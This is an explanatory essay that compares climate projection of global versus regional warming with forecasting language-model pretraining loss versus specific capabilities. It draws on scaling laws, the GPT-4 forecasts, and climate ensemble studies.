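# Global mean temperature and regional climate impacts as an analogy for pretraining loss and downstream capabilities

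## What is being compared

For a given path of greenhouse gas emissions, climate scientists can project the planet's average warming much better than they can project rainfall, heatwaves or damage in one district. Large language models are the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The companies that build them can similarly forecast a model's loss, which is its average error in predicting text, much better than they can forecast whether the finished model will be able to add numbers or write programs. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, used the weather to explain this in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*.

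Patel had asked whether anyone could say at what loss a particular ability would appear. Amodei answered that this is "much less predictable" than the loss itself. He said the loss, a statistical average, is "super predictable", sometimes to several significant figures, a precision he would not have expected outside physics. Specific abilities are very hard to predict and sometimes arrive very abruptly, he said, giving arithmetic and coding as examples from the time of OpenAI's early models GPT-2 and GPT-3. He then compared this to the weather, where forecasters can predict long-run averages far better than conditions on any single day.

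*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022), which Amodei co-authored, had described the same contrast a year earlier, calling it a paradoxical combination of predictable loss over a broad range of text and unpredictable specific capabilities. Its clearest example is three-digit addition. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) got less than 1% of sums right, the version with 13 billion got 8%, and the full model, with 175 billion, got 80%. DeepMind's Gopher model behaved similarly on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge and reasoning where guessing earns 25%. Every version below 6 billion parameters scored under 30%, and the full version, with 280 billion, scored 60%. Ganguli and colleagues also explained the contrast by comparing it to weather, writing that daily weather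 is less predictable than seasonal averages because individual data points can vary much more than broad averages.

Both versions of the image compare an average over time with a single day. The day is harder to predict because the climate system is chaotic, according to *AR6 WGI Annex VII* (2021), the glossary of the United Nations' climate panel, the IPCC. Very small changes in the system's starting state lead to large and apparently unpredictable changes later. This limits predictions of its state at a specific moment, although changes in its statistics may still be predictable.

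Global mean temperature and regional climate also differ in that one is an average over the planet and the other belongs to a place. The climate of a place is already an average over time, by convention over 30 years. A planner who wants to know the typical July rainfall in Nairobi in the 2050s is not asking about the weather on any one day, so the chaos of daily weather cannot be the whole reason the question is difficult. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (October 2026) similarly treats climate projection as a different problem from weather forecasting, rather than the same problem with a longer lead time.

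A model's ability to add is more like a local climate than a day's weather. A single answer is something like a day's weather, since the same model may get a sum right on one attempt and wrong on the next. Over a thousand sums, the luck of single attempts averages out into a stable success rate. The 8% and 80% for GPT-3 are rates of this kind. They are fairly easy to measure once the model exists, but hard to forecast beforehand.

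### Global mean temperature

Global mean temperature is the area-weighted average of near-surface temperature over the whole Earth. To calculate it, one divides the surface into regions, multiplies the temperature T of each region by its share a of the Earth's area, and adds up the results:

global mean = a₁T₁ + a₂T₂ + … + aₙTₙ, where the shares a add up to 1.

The weights are necessary because the cells of an ordinary latitude-longitude grid shrink towards the poles, so a plain average would count the Arctic too heavily. The IPCC distinguishes two versions of this average. Climate model studies often report the first, which uses air temperature everywhere. The second uses sea surface temperature wherever the ocean is free of ice. The difference doesn't affect the comparison with loss. Global warming is the rise in this average above a baseline, usually the years 1850 to 1900, measured over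 20 or 30 years to remove year-to-year fluctuations.

A projection is a calculation of future climate that assumes a given path of emissions, even though those emissions may never happen. Climate scientists distinguish it from a prediction, which starts from the climate's state at a particular time and estimates how it will actually evolve, for example over the next season or decade. The emissions in a projection are a forcing, an outside influence on the climate. Other forcings include aerosols, volcanic eruptions, variations in the sun and changes in land use.

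### Loss and capability

A language model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. At each position, the model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and training adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, describes this process as training a compressor or, equivalently, a predictor.

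Pretraining loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. If those probabilities are p₁, p₂ and so on, then

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n.

Suppose a text continues with the tokens "it", "rained" and "today", and the model gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8 as each came up. The negative logarithms of these probabilities are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22. They add up to 2.30, and dividing by three gives a loss of 0.77. If the model had given each of these tokens a probability of 1, the loss would be zero. The logarithm penalizes low probabilities heavily, so the token with a probability of 0.25 accounts for 60% of the total.

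Many researchers report perplexity instead, which is e raised to the power of the loss. Here it is 2.15, so the model did about as well as an even guess among slightly more than two tokens. For comparison, an untrained model, guessing evenly among 248,320 possible tokens, has a perplexity of exactly 248,320 and a loss of 12.4, according to the online course chapter *Evaluation*. Some papers also change the base of the logarithm. *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) uses base 2, which makes the loss the number of bits per token that an ideal compression program would need to store the text. The three tokens above would take 1, 2 and 0.32 bits, an average of 1.11. This is the same quantity in different units, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit.

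Post-training is everything developers do to a model after pretraining, including fine-tuning on selected examples and reinforcement learning, in which they reward the model for successful outputs. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), says that models learn during post-training to solve science problems, write code and act as helpful assistants, among other things. Pretraining loss does not depend on post-training. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that a measure of pretraining alone is "missing at least half the picture". Amodei's 2023 remark therefore applies to less of the training process than it once did. In a later interview with Amodei on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel observed that the public had long been able to see how loss improves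 with computing power, but that there was no publicly known equivalent for reinforcement learning.

A downstream capability is a model's ability to do a particular task. Researchers usually measure it with a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or exercises with a rule for marking the answers, and report the share the model gets right.

### From the average to the particulars

The comparison is more useful with an intermediate step. Global warming changes a region's climate, which then affects harvests, rivers and health. Similarly, overall pretraining loss includes the loss on one kind of text, and a lower loss on that text may lead to success at a task.

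| | Average | One part | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate | Global mean temperature | Regional climate: temperature, rainfall and extremes in one area | Impacts on people and ecosystems |
| Language models | Overall pretraining loss | Loss on one kind of text, such as program code | Success rate on a task |

This correspondence goes further than anything Amodei or Ganguli and colleagues proposed, and it holds better in some columns than in others.

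Global mean temperature and pretraining loss are both averages over parts that can differ widely. In *Paloma*, Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) point out that researchers commonly report perplexity on a single undivided body of text, although that text consists of many domains with different kinds of language. Their benchmark measures how well a model predicts 546 such domains separately. A large change in one small part can also barely move either average. Suppose one token in every thousand is the answer to a sum, and a new model gives these tokens a probability of 0.8 where the old one gave 0.01. The loss on those tokens falls by 4.4, but the overall loss falls by only 0.0044. Similarly, Spain covers about a thousandth of the Earth's surface, so if Spain alone warmed by 4.4 °C, the global mean would rise by only 0.0044 °C. Ganguli and colleagues make the general point that any specific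 task is "a tiny slice" of what a model predicts, so performance on it can change quickly while overall performance changes smoothly.

However, geography fixes each region's weight in the global mean, but the weight of each kind of text in the overall loss depends on which text the developer chooses to test on. OpenAI, for example, calculates its published figures on a fixed set of material from its own codebase (Cotra and Denain, 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*), and the same model would have a different loss on novels.

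The most important difference is that global mean temperature is an average of regional temperatures, while loss is an average over tokens rather than abilities. Anyone who knows the temperature and area of every region can calculate the global mean exactly. Knowing a model's success rate on every known benchmark would not allow anyone to calculate its loss, because abilities are not portions of text. Predicting one token may require several abilities, and one ability may help predict tokens throughout the text. Amodei gave Patel two examples of what predicting the next word can require. After "two plus two equals", a model needs arithmetic. In a story where one character removes an object while another is out of the room, it needs some account of what the absent character believes. Amodei also suggested that if larger models ever stopped improving, the reason might be that high-level programming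 depends on a few rare tokens, which more common ones would outweigh in the loss.

Climate has a weaker form of the same problem. Global mean temperature is an average of regional temperatures and does not include rainfall. Warming affects regional rainfall, but projecting local rain requires additional physics.

In the last column, the quantity changes on both sides of the analogy, from degrees to tonnes of wheat or flooded houses, and from probabilities to right or wrong answers. The change can hide steady progress. Amodei described models whose probability of giving the correct answer to a sum rose from one in a million to one in 100,000 and then to one in 1,000 before they began to get the sum right. A benchmark that counts only correct answers would show almost none of this improvement.

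A success rate is also not yet an impact in the climate sense, which the IPCC defines as a consequence for natural and human systems. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) writes in an explainer on emergent capabilities that working out what benchmark results mean for the real world may be even harder than predicting the results. A full counterpart to flood damage would be something like jobs lost or crimes committed with a model's help, which no benchmark measures directly.

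### The claims to be tested

The analogy makes three claims, and they need different kinds of evidence.

One claim is that the averages are predictable, which in both fields can only mean predictable under stated assumptions. A warming projection assumes a path of emissions, and a loss forecast assumes a model size, an amount of data and an amount of computing power. CSET makes the same distinction for AI. How large a model companies will train next year is partly an economic question, whereas what a model of known scale will be able to do is a scientific one. Evidence for the claim has to come from loss forecasts made before developers trained the models, and from past warming projections that scientists can now check against the emissions that actually occurred.

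Another claim is that the particulars are much less predictable. Recent comments on loss fit this so far. Kaplan writes that researchers can use loss to forecast the strength of a model after pretraining. When OpenAI published its loss figures in November 2026, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky replied, in a post that Mowshowitz quotes, that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would fall where on that scale. This is compatible with Kaplan's statement, which is about general strength. But a lack of successful forecasts does not show that forecasting is impossible. Local rainfall and task success may be hard to predict in principle or only with present methods, and the difference matters a good deal.

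The third claim is that methods for predicting particulars from an average carry over from one field to the other. Climate scientists have spent decades on downscaling, which means deriving local information from the coarse output of a global model, and AI researchers have begun to fit curves that predict benchmark scores from loss. This claim has the most practical value, but it does not follow from the first two, because two quantities may both be hard to predict for unrelated reasons. Downscaling depends on a relation between large-scale conditions and local weather that scientists can either simulate from physics or estimate from records. To use a similar method, AI researchers would need a relation between loss and task success that they can estimate on existing models and that still holds for the next one.

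## Why average warming and average loss can be predicted

Averaging removes much of the noise from a quantity, but that alone does not make it easy to forecast. GPT-3's addition scores were averages over many sums, yet they jumped from 8% to 80% between one model size and the next. To forecast an average, researchers also need a stable relation between it and something they can know or assume beforehand. Physics largely explains how global mean temperature depends on forcing, and experiments have shown how pretraining loss depends on model size and the amount of training data.

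### What averaging does

Suppose an average has n independent parts, and each part fluctuates around its expected value by a typical amount s (its standard deviation). Some parts will be too high and others too low, so the fluctuations partly cancel. The typical error of the average is

s / √n.

A hundred times as many parts therefore make the error ten times smaller.

The loss on single tokens varies a great deal, because some words are obvious and others are nearly impossible to guess. Suppose the standard deviation is 3. An average over 100 tokens would then have a typical error of 0.3, which is far too much when the loss itself is around 2. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used a test set of 660 million tokens of web text, and over that many independent tokens the error would be about 0.0001. Tokens are not independent, since a passage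 of dense legal prose is difficult throughout. But even if the losses on all the tokens in each passage of 1,024 were too high or too low together, the test set would still contain about 640,000 independent passages, and the error would be about 0.004. Developers also compare models on the same text, so a difficult passage raises every model's loss and has little effect on the differences between them.

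Regional temperatures cancel less well, because neighbouring regions tend to be warm or cold at the same time. If the average correlation between two regions is r, the typical error of the mean becomes

s × √((1 + (n − 1)r) / n),

which never falls below s√r, however many regions there are. Take 1,000 regions of equal size whose temperatures each fluctuate by 1 °C. If they were independent, their mean would fluctuate by only 0.03 °C. With an average correlation of just 0.02, it fluctuates by 0.14 °C.

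The real global mean varies from year to year by about this much. Climate Change Tracker's *Progress of Global Climate Change 2025* reports that observed warming fell from 1.5 °C in 2024 to 1.39 °C in 2025. The high figure for 2024 was due to an unusually warm North Atlantic and to El Niño, a recurring warming of the tropical Pacific. Human-caused warming was 1.38 °C in 2025 and was rising by about 0.27 °C per decade, so the one-year drop was as large as four years of the underlying trend.

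### Energy balance and cumulative emissions

The Earth warms when it absorbs more energy from the sun than it radiates to space. Winds and currents carry heat from one region to another, but moving heat around does not change the planet's total, which is a large part of why the global mean is simpler than its parts. A forcing F, in watts per square metre, upsets the balance. As the surface warms by ΔT, the planet radiates more energy, by an amount λ per degree that includes feedbacks such as changes in clouds and water vapour. The deep ocean takes up a further amount κ per degree. If the forcing changes slowly, these flows roughly offset it, so that

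ΔT = F / (λ + κ).

Hausfather, Drake and colleagues explain in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (2020) that this linear relation should hold as long as deep ocean temperatures stay roughly constant. They put the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide (CO₂) at 3.7 watts per square metre. If λ and κ add up to 2, that forcing produces 1.85 °C of warming.

Warming has an even simpler relation to the total CO₂ that people have emitted. The IPCC's *Summary for Policymakers* (2021) describes it as near-linear, with a best estimate of 0.45 °C for every 1,000 billion tonnes. People emitted about 2,390 billion tonnes between 1850 and 2019, which gives 2.39 × 0.45 = 1.08 °C of warming from CO₂ alone. A tonne emitted in 1950 adds about as much warming as a tonne emitted in 2019, so projecting the warming from CO₂ requires little more than the total emitted. The IPCC has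 high confidence in this linear relation only over a certain range of emissions, and it cites limited evidence for applying it if people begin to remove more CO₂ than they emit.

The slope of the line is much less certain than its shape. The IPCC's likely range runs from 0.27 to 0.63 °C per 1,000 billion tonnes, so the upper end is more than twice the lower. Amodei described predicting loss to several significant figures, but climate scientists cannot project warming that precisely.

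### How past projections of warming fared

Hausfather and colleagues searched the literature for old projections that gave both a future temperature and the forcing behind it. They evaluated 17 of these, the earliest from 1970 and the latest from the IPCC's 2001 report. The researchers compared each projection with the warming that followed, up to 2017 or the end of the projection, and counted it as consistent with observations if the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two included zero. Ten of the 17 were consistent, four projected too much warming, and three projected too little.

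A projection can fail this test because its physics is wrong or because people emitted more or less than it assumed. To separate the two, Hausfather and colleagues also compared the warming per unit of forcing in each model with the observed value. On this second test, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations.

The best-known case is a 1988 projection by James Hansen and colleagues at NASA. Their middle scenario, which they considered perhaps the most plausible, overestimated later warming by about 54%. But it assumed that forcing would grow 27% faster than it did, mainly because of methane and halocarbons (industrial gases that include refrigerants). When Hausfather and colleagues adjusted for this, the projection was consistent with observed warming.

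Hausfather and colleagues also gave each projection a skill score, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than assuming no change. The correction raised some scores and lowered others, leaving the average at 0.69. Hansen's middle scenario rose from 0.48 to 0.79, while a 1970 projection by J. Murray Mitchell fell from 0.91 to 0.41. Several models from the 1970s contained two errors that offset each other. They left out the time the ocean takes to absorb heat, which exaggerated the warming from a given forcing, and every forcing except CO₂, which made the total forcing too small. A 2019 post about the findings on RealClimate, a blog by climate scientists, concluded that current models are probably "getting things right for mostly the right reasons".

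Later evaluations are more mixed. Climate scientists run their models in coordinated rounds. The long-term trends in CMIP5, the round from about 2011, fit actual temperatures well, according to a RealClimate page updated in January 2026. The next round, CMIP6, did worse. Its average has warmed about 25% faster than the real world over the past 55 years, according to Skeptical Science's *Comparing climate models with observations*, because some of its models warm by more than 5 °C when CO₂ doubles. The IPCC therefore produced its own assessed projections instead of using the plain average of these models. RealClimate shows both the full group and a screened one, which includes only models that warm by between 1.4 and 2.2 °C by the time a gradual rise has doubled CO₂.

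Aris (2026), in *The world is on track to warm 25% more*, reported on a study that contradicts this screening. The study graded the models in a new way and found that the discarded ones were the accurate ones. On that grading, existing policies would lead to 3.25 °C of warming instead of 2.6 °C. This is a press account of a single study, and it conflicts with the comparison by Skeptical Science. Both sides still expect temperature to keep rising with forcing, but they disagree about how steeply.

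### A formula for loss

Kaplan and colleagues showed in 2020 that loss also follows a simple curve. They trained language models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters and found power laws, some of which held over more than seven orders of magnitude. In a power law, multiplying the input by a fixed factor multiplies the output by another fixed factor. Each doubling of the parameter count multiplied the loss by about 0.95 when neither data nor computing power limited the model's performance. The model's shape hardly mattered, since changing the ratio of its width to its depth by a factor of 40 affected loss only slightly.

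A later formula takes model size and data into account together. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models at DeepMind, with up to 16 billion parameters, and fitted the equation

L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ,

where L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss of an ideal predictor. It is above zero because even a perfect predictor cannot know exactly which word a writer will choose next. A/Nᵃ is the extra loss from the model's limited size, which would remain even if its training were perfect. B/Dᵇ is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text.

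The fitted values were E = 1.6934, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.3392 and b = 0.2849. They give the following results for Gopher and for Chinchilla, a smaller model that Hoffmann and colleagues trained with about the same computing power and much more text:

| | Parameters (N) | Tokens (D) | E | A/Nᵃ | B/Dᵇ | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.6934 | 0.0532 | 0.2206 | 1.9672 |
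| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.6934 | 0.0852 | 0.1423 | 1.9209 |

The formula predicts a lower loss for Chinchilla than for Gopher because Chinchilla's additional data lowers loss more than its smaller size raises it. When Hoffmann and colleagues tested the two models on a varied collection of texts, Chinchilla predicted every part of the collection better than Gopher did. The formula also shows that loss falls gradually because halving the last term takes about 11 times as many tokens.

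The exact numbers are less certain than the shape of the curve. Rounding the exponents to 0.34 and 0.28, as Hoffmann and colleagues did in print, raises Chinchilla's predicted loss by about 0.019, two-fifths of its advantage over Gopher. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), by Besiroglu and colleagues, recovered the more precise values from comments in the original paper's source files. When they refitted the formula to data from that paper, they got a B of about 2,085 instead of 410.7, with a standard error of almost 1,300. They also argued that the original confidence interval for one exponent, which says how fast the best model size grows with computing power, was implausibly narrow. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) confirms this, with an interval more than forty times as wide. The main practical conclusion, that developers should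 increase model size and data in equal proportion, survived.

Forecasting a larger run is a harder test of a formula than fitting existing runs. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted the Hoffmann formula to smaller runs and used it to predict runs with more computing power. The paper concluded that the formula is "not a great predictive model", and the errors grew as the gap in computing power between the fitted and predicted runs widened. Hoffmann and colleagues had already noticed a slight bend in their own results, which made projections from very small models differ from those based on larger ones.

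Researchers also have no agreed explanation for why loss follows a power law. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) calls the reason unclear, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on deep learning theory, treats such laws as local empirical models because their slopes differ between experimental settings. AI researchers know only that the curve has held so far, whereas conservation of energy gives climate scientists a reason to expect that warming will keep following forcing beyond the observed range, and some idea of when it would stop.

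### The GPT-4 forecasts

The best-known forecast of this kind is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI trained smaller models by the same method, using at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power, and measured their loss on internal code that was not in the training data. It then fitted the curve L = aCᵇ + c, where C is computing power and c is the loss that more computing power cannot remove. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI used the curve to predict the final loss with high accuracy, without using any results from the run.

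OpenAI also forecast one of GPT-4's capabilities, solving the short Python programming problems in the HumanEval benchmark. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and divided the rest into six groups by difficulty, based on smaller models' results. Before training ended, it registered predictions of GPT-4's pass rate, the share of attempts that work, for each group, using models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computing power. The predictions for the third-easiest group were very accurate and most of the others were almost as good, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

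Two choices made this task more predictable than most. OpenAI forecast the average logarithm of the pass rate over a group of problems, which is calculated much like loss. It also kept only problems that every model in the comparison had solved at least once in a large number of attempts, because a pass rate close to zero is nearly impossible to measure and a problem that small models never solve provides no trend to extrapolate.

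OpenAI gave Hindsight Neglect as an example of a capability that remained hard to predict. In this task, a model judges whether a bet was a good decision given the odds, regardless of the outcome. Among earlier models, larger ones had done worse. That trend suggested GPT-4 would do worse still, but it did much better.

The loss forecast is stronger evidence than a curve fitted afterwards, because OpenAI made it before the result existed. But it covered only one model, and OpenAI chose to publish it. The climate evidence is more systematic, because Hausfather and colleagues evaluated every early projection they found that met their criteria, including the inaccurate ones.

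### What each forecast assumes

Warming projections depend on future emissions, which in turn depend on population, technology and politics. Hausfather and colleagues argue that climate modellers shouldn't be expected to predict these, and modellers usually project warming for several emissions paths instead. Scientists can later substitute the forcing that actually occurred and judge the physics separately, as with Hansen's projection.

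A loss forecast assumes that the developer will train the large model in the same way as the small ones, and even one setting can matter. Kaplan and colleagues had advised developers with ten times the computing power to make their models 5.5 times as large and use 1.8 times as many tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing both equally, by about 3.2 times each. They traced part of the disagreement to the learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes the parameters. Kaplan and colleagues had lowered it on the same schedule in every run, which made shorter training look less effective than it was.

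Changes to the whole training recipe have much larger effects. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using public datasets and model designs from each year between 2019 and 2025. At a fixed computing budget, the newer data helped as much as having 12 times the computing power, and the newer designs as much as having 3.7 times. A curve fitted to the 2019 recipe would therefore be of little use for predicting the loss of a model trained with the 2025 one.

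A forecast of loss is also specific to the kind of text used. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) gives values for the Hoffmann formula fitted to C4, a collection of web pages. These values predict a loss of 2.02, instead of 1.92, for a model with Chinchilla's size and amount of training. Kaplan and colleagues tested their models on other kinds of text, such as books and Wikipedia, and found that the loss was higher by a roughly constant amount but improved along with the loss on the original text.

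AI developers have one advantage over climate scientists: they choose the model size, data and training method themselves, while no one has that much control over the world's emissions. Outsiders forecasting a company's next model lack that advantage, and extrapolating from the company's past losses over time is risky. For example, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham report that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025.

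## Where predictability is lost between global warming and local impacts

A projection of 2 °C of global warming is not enough to predict how much a particular town will warm, or how its rainfall and flood damage will change. To estimate those, climate scientists also need to know how the warming will vary across the planet, how it will change rain and wind, and how natural fluctuations will affect the local climate in the meantime. Predictability falls along this chain, but more for some local quantities than for others. Scientists can project some almost as well as the global mean, but cannot tell whether others will increase or decrease.

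### The pattern of warming

Little predictability is lost between the global mean and the broad pattern of warming. Land warms more than ocean, partly because drier ground cools less by evaporation. The Arctic warms most, in part because melting sea ice exposes open water, which absorbs more sunlight in summer and releases heat to the air later in the year. Deser, Phillips and colleagues (2010), in *Uncertainty in climate change projections*, compared the 2050s with 2005 to 2014 in one climate model. Winters became warmer everywhere, by up to about 6 °C over the Arctic Ocean and the land around it. In summer, the Arctic had no extra warming.

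Shaw and Stevens (2025), in *The other climate crisis*, count the faster warming of land and of the Arctic among climate science's successful predictions. They attribute this success to combining physical laws with the assumption that large and small spatial scales are well separated. Under this assumption, a model can calculate winds on a coarse grid and estimate the clouds inside each grid cell from the cell's average conditions.

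Researchers still disagree about how well models reproduce the amount of Arctic warming. *Confronting Earth System Model trends with observations* (Simpson, Shaw and colleagues, 2025) reviews how well models reproduce past trends and reports that observed Arctic warming lies within the models' range, but that models may underestimate how much faster the Arctic has warmed than the rest of the planet. In contrast, *Observed fingerprint of global warming exposes model biases in regional climate attribution* (Aru, Olonscheck and colleagues, 2026) found that models exaggerate the part of Arctic warming that comes from forcing. Neither paper questions that the Arctic is warming, but they differ on whether natural fluctuations have recently strengthened or weakened the trend.

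### Rain

Air can hold about 7% more water vapour for each degree of warming, but global mean precipitation rises by only about 1 to 3% per degree. Precipitation rises more slowly because vapour releases heat when it condenses into rain, and the atmosphere cannot keep producing rain faster than it loses that heat, mostly by radiation.

This has a consequence for the winds. Treat rain as the amount of vapour in the air multiplied by the rate at which rising air carries it upwards. If vapour increases by 7% and rain by 2%, the rate of overturning must change by a factor of

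1.02 / 1.07 = 0.95,

which is a slowdown of about 5% per degree. According to Simpson and colleagues, observations do now show a weakening of the overturning circulation, although models exaggerate it in the tropics.

None of these percentages applies to a single place. As air gets moister, rain tends to increase where winds bring in more vapour than they carry away, and to decrease where they carry away more than they bring in. In the runs that Deser and colleagues analysed, winter precipitation rose along the equator by up to about 2 mm a day and fell on either side of it. The subtropics generally became drier and the higher latitudes wetter, mostly by less than half a millimetre a day. These gains and losses partly cancel, leaving a small rise in the global mean.

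Tropical rain is especially sensitive to errors in local warming because it depends on how much a patch of ocean warms compared with the tropics as a whole. Subtracting the tropical average removes the part of the warming that scientists predict best. If the tropical ocean warms by 1.6 °C on average, a patch that warms by 1.8 °C will tend to get more rain, and one that warms by 1.4 °C will tend to get less. An error of 0.4 °C in the local warming would be tolerable in a temperature projection, but here it reverses the sign of the rainfall change.

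### Winds and storm tracks

Winds determine whether a place receives mild, moist air from the sea or cold, dry air from the interior of a continent. The planet's energy balance constrains its total heat, but winds respond to temperature differences between regions, and warming changes these in conflicting ways. Near the surface, the fast-warming Arctic reduces the temperature contrast between pole and equator, which tends to weaken the mid-latitude westerly winds. Several kilometres up, tropical air warms faster than the surface below it, which increases the pole-to-equator contrast at that height. The effect on storm tracks depends on which influence is stronger, which can vary with the region, the season and the model.

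Deser, Phillips and colleagues (2014), in *Projecting North American Climate over the Next 50 Years*, compared trends in winter air pressure from 2010 to 2060 in one run from each of nine models. Over the North Pacific, pressure fell in some models and rose in others. Successive generations of models have also left it unclear whether the Australian monsoon will bring more rain or less.

Some changes in circulation are still predictable. Simpson and colleagues note that models correctly projected a poleward shift in the Southern Hemisphere's westerly winds as the ozone layer thinned, and a pause in that shift once ozone began to recover. Models also reproduce a weakening of the summer jet stream over Eurasia, which researchers attribute to aerosols. In both cases, a strong forcing acted on the winds in a consistent direction.

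Deser and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the nine-model comparison. Each run contains its own random fluctuations, so the models' trends could differ even if their physics were the same.

### Forty runs of one model

Climate scientists call these fluctuations internal variability because they arise without any change in forcing. To measure it, they use a large ensemble, which consists of many runs of one model that differ only by tiny changes to the starting state. Deser and colleagues used 40 runs of the CCSM3 model. All had the same emissions, and carbon dioxide rose from about 380 parts per million in 2000 to 570 in 2060. The runs began with the same ocean, land and sea ice, but their starting atmospheres came from different days in December 1999 and January 2000.

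The average over all 40 runs is the forced response, since the random fluctuations largely cancel. Whatever remains in a single run after subtracting that average is internal variability. In their 2014 paper, Deser and colleagues split the trends for the contiguous United States from 2010 to 2060 in this way:

| Run | Quantity | Forced response | Internal variability | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
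| 16 | Winter temperature | +2.1 °C | −1.3 °C | +0.8 °C |
| 22 | Winter temperature | +2.1 °C | +1.3 °C | +3.4 °C |
| 9 | Summer rain | +0.13 mm a day | −0.31 mm a day | −0.18 mm a day |
| 27 | Summer rain | +0.13 mm a day | +0.31 mm a day | +0.44 mm a day |

The two winter runs have identical physics and emissions, but one warms the country four times as much as the other. Even the direction of the change in rain differs, with the country getting drier in one run and wetter in the other. These are national averages, and the runs can differ more for single states.

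Chance can produce a trend lasting 50 years, even though the atmosphere's state has little influence on the weather more than a few weeks later. Deser and colleagues tested this with a separate simulation of the atmosphere alone, lasting 10,000 years, in which sea temperatures repeated the same seasonal cycle every year. They cut it into 178 stretches of 56 years. Outside the tropics, the pressure trends in these stretches varied about as much as those in the 40 full runs, because half a century is not long enough for random weather to average out. In the tropics, the ocean adds to the variation, and rainfall trends varied two to three times as much when it could respond.

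The pressure patterns explain much of the variation on land. In one of the 40 runs, pressure rose over the North Pacific and northerly winds brought cold air into Canada. In another, pressure fell over the North Pacific and southerly winds brought in mild air from the sea. The forced change in winter pressure was at most 1 to 2 hectopascals, compared with 6 to 8 for the random change.

### Signal and noise

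A signal-to-noise ratio compares the forced trend with the typical size of the random ones:

signal-to-noise = |forced trend| / standard deviation of the trends across runs.

Deser and colleagues found ratios of 4 to 5 for summer temperature over the western and eastern United States, and generally below 1 for rain across the contiguous United States. If the random trends follow a normal distribution, a ratio of 4 means that fewer than one run in 30,000 would show cooling. With a ratio of 0.5, almost a third of runs would have a rainfall trend in the opposite direction to the forced one.

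The 2010 paper gives similar ratios for winter trends over parts of northern Europe and Asia, with somewhat different areas for each variable. It also gives a formula for the number of runs that scientists need in order to detect a forced change with 95% confidence,

N = 8 / (signal-to-noise)²,

with 4 in place of 8 for temperature, because its direction is known beforehand. Applied to those ratios, the formula and the normal distribution give:

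| Winter trend, 2005–2060 | Signal-to-noise | Chance that one run has the opposite sign | Runs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 3.5 | 0.02% | 1 |
| Precipitation | 0.9 | 18% | 10 |
| Air pressure | 0.5 | 31% | 32 |

More runs give a better estimate of the forced response, but they do not narrow the range of what may happen. A water manager will experience one of the 40 futures, not their average. Mankovich, Gavrilov and Camps-Valls (2026) point out in *Disentangling Forced and Internal Climate Variability in Single Realizations* that the Earth provides only one run, which nobody can repeat from a different starting state.

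The noise estimate depends on the model. Deser and colleagues repeated their analysis with 17 runs of a German model, ECHAM5. In the middle of North America, its signal-to-noise ratio for winter temperature was 3 to 4, compared with 1 to 2 in CCSM3. The contrast between temperature and rain appeared in both models, so it is better supported than any single ratio.

### Which uncertainty better models could remove

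Internal variability would remain even if scientists had a perfect model. Differences between models would not. Telling the two apart helps to answer whether a local quantity is hard to predict in principle or only with present methods. *What to expect when you’re expecting a better climate model*, a post on the climate blog Metamodel, makes this comparison for several places, using results from Lehner and colleagues (2020):

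| Quantity, late this century | Largest source of uncertainty | What a perfect model would change |
|---|---|---|
| Global mean temperature | Future emissions | Emissions would still be unknown |
| Summer temperature in southern Europe | Future emissions | At most 30% of the uncertainty would go |
| Winter precipitation in Seattle | Internal variability, over 70% | Very little |
| Summer rainfall in the Sahel | Differences between models | Much of the uncertainty would go |

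Southern European summers are therefore more like the global mean than like Seattle's rain, although the summers and the rain are both regional. Better models could considerably narrow the range for the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara, but internal variability would then be the largest remaining source of uncertainty. The percentages come from current models, so they are affected by any errors in how those models simulate natural fluctuations.

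Deser, Knutti and colleagues (2012), in *Communication of the Role of Natural Variability in Future North American Climate*, likewise found that places with little natural variability have a more predictable future, "even on small scales". In the 2014 ensembles, for example, the chance of warmer winters over 50 years exceeded 95% in both models at all but a few North American locations. The chance of wetter winters generally exceeded 85% in northern Canada, where the forced increase in precipitation is strong. In summer, however, a wetter trend was about as likely as a drier one over much of the rest of the continent.

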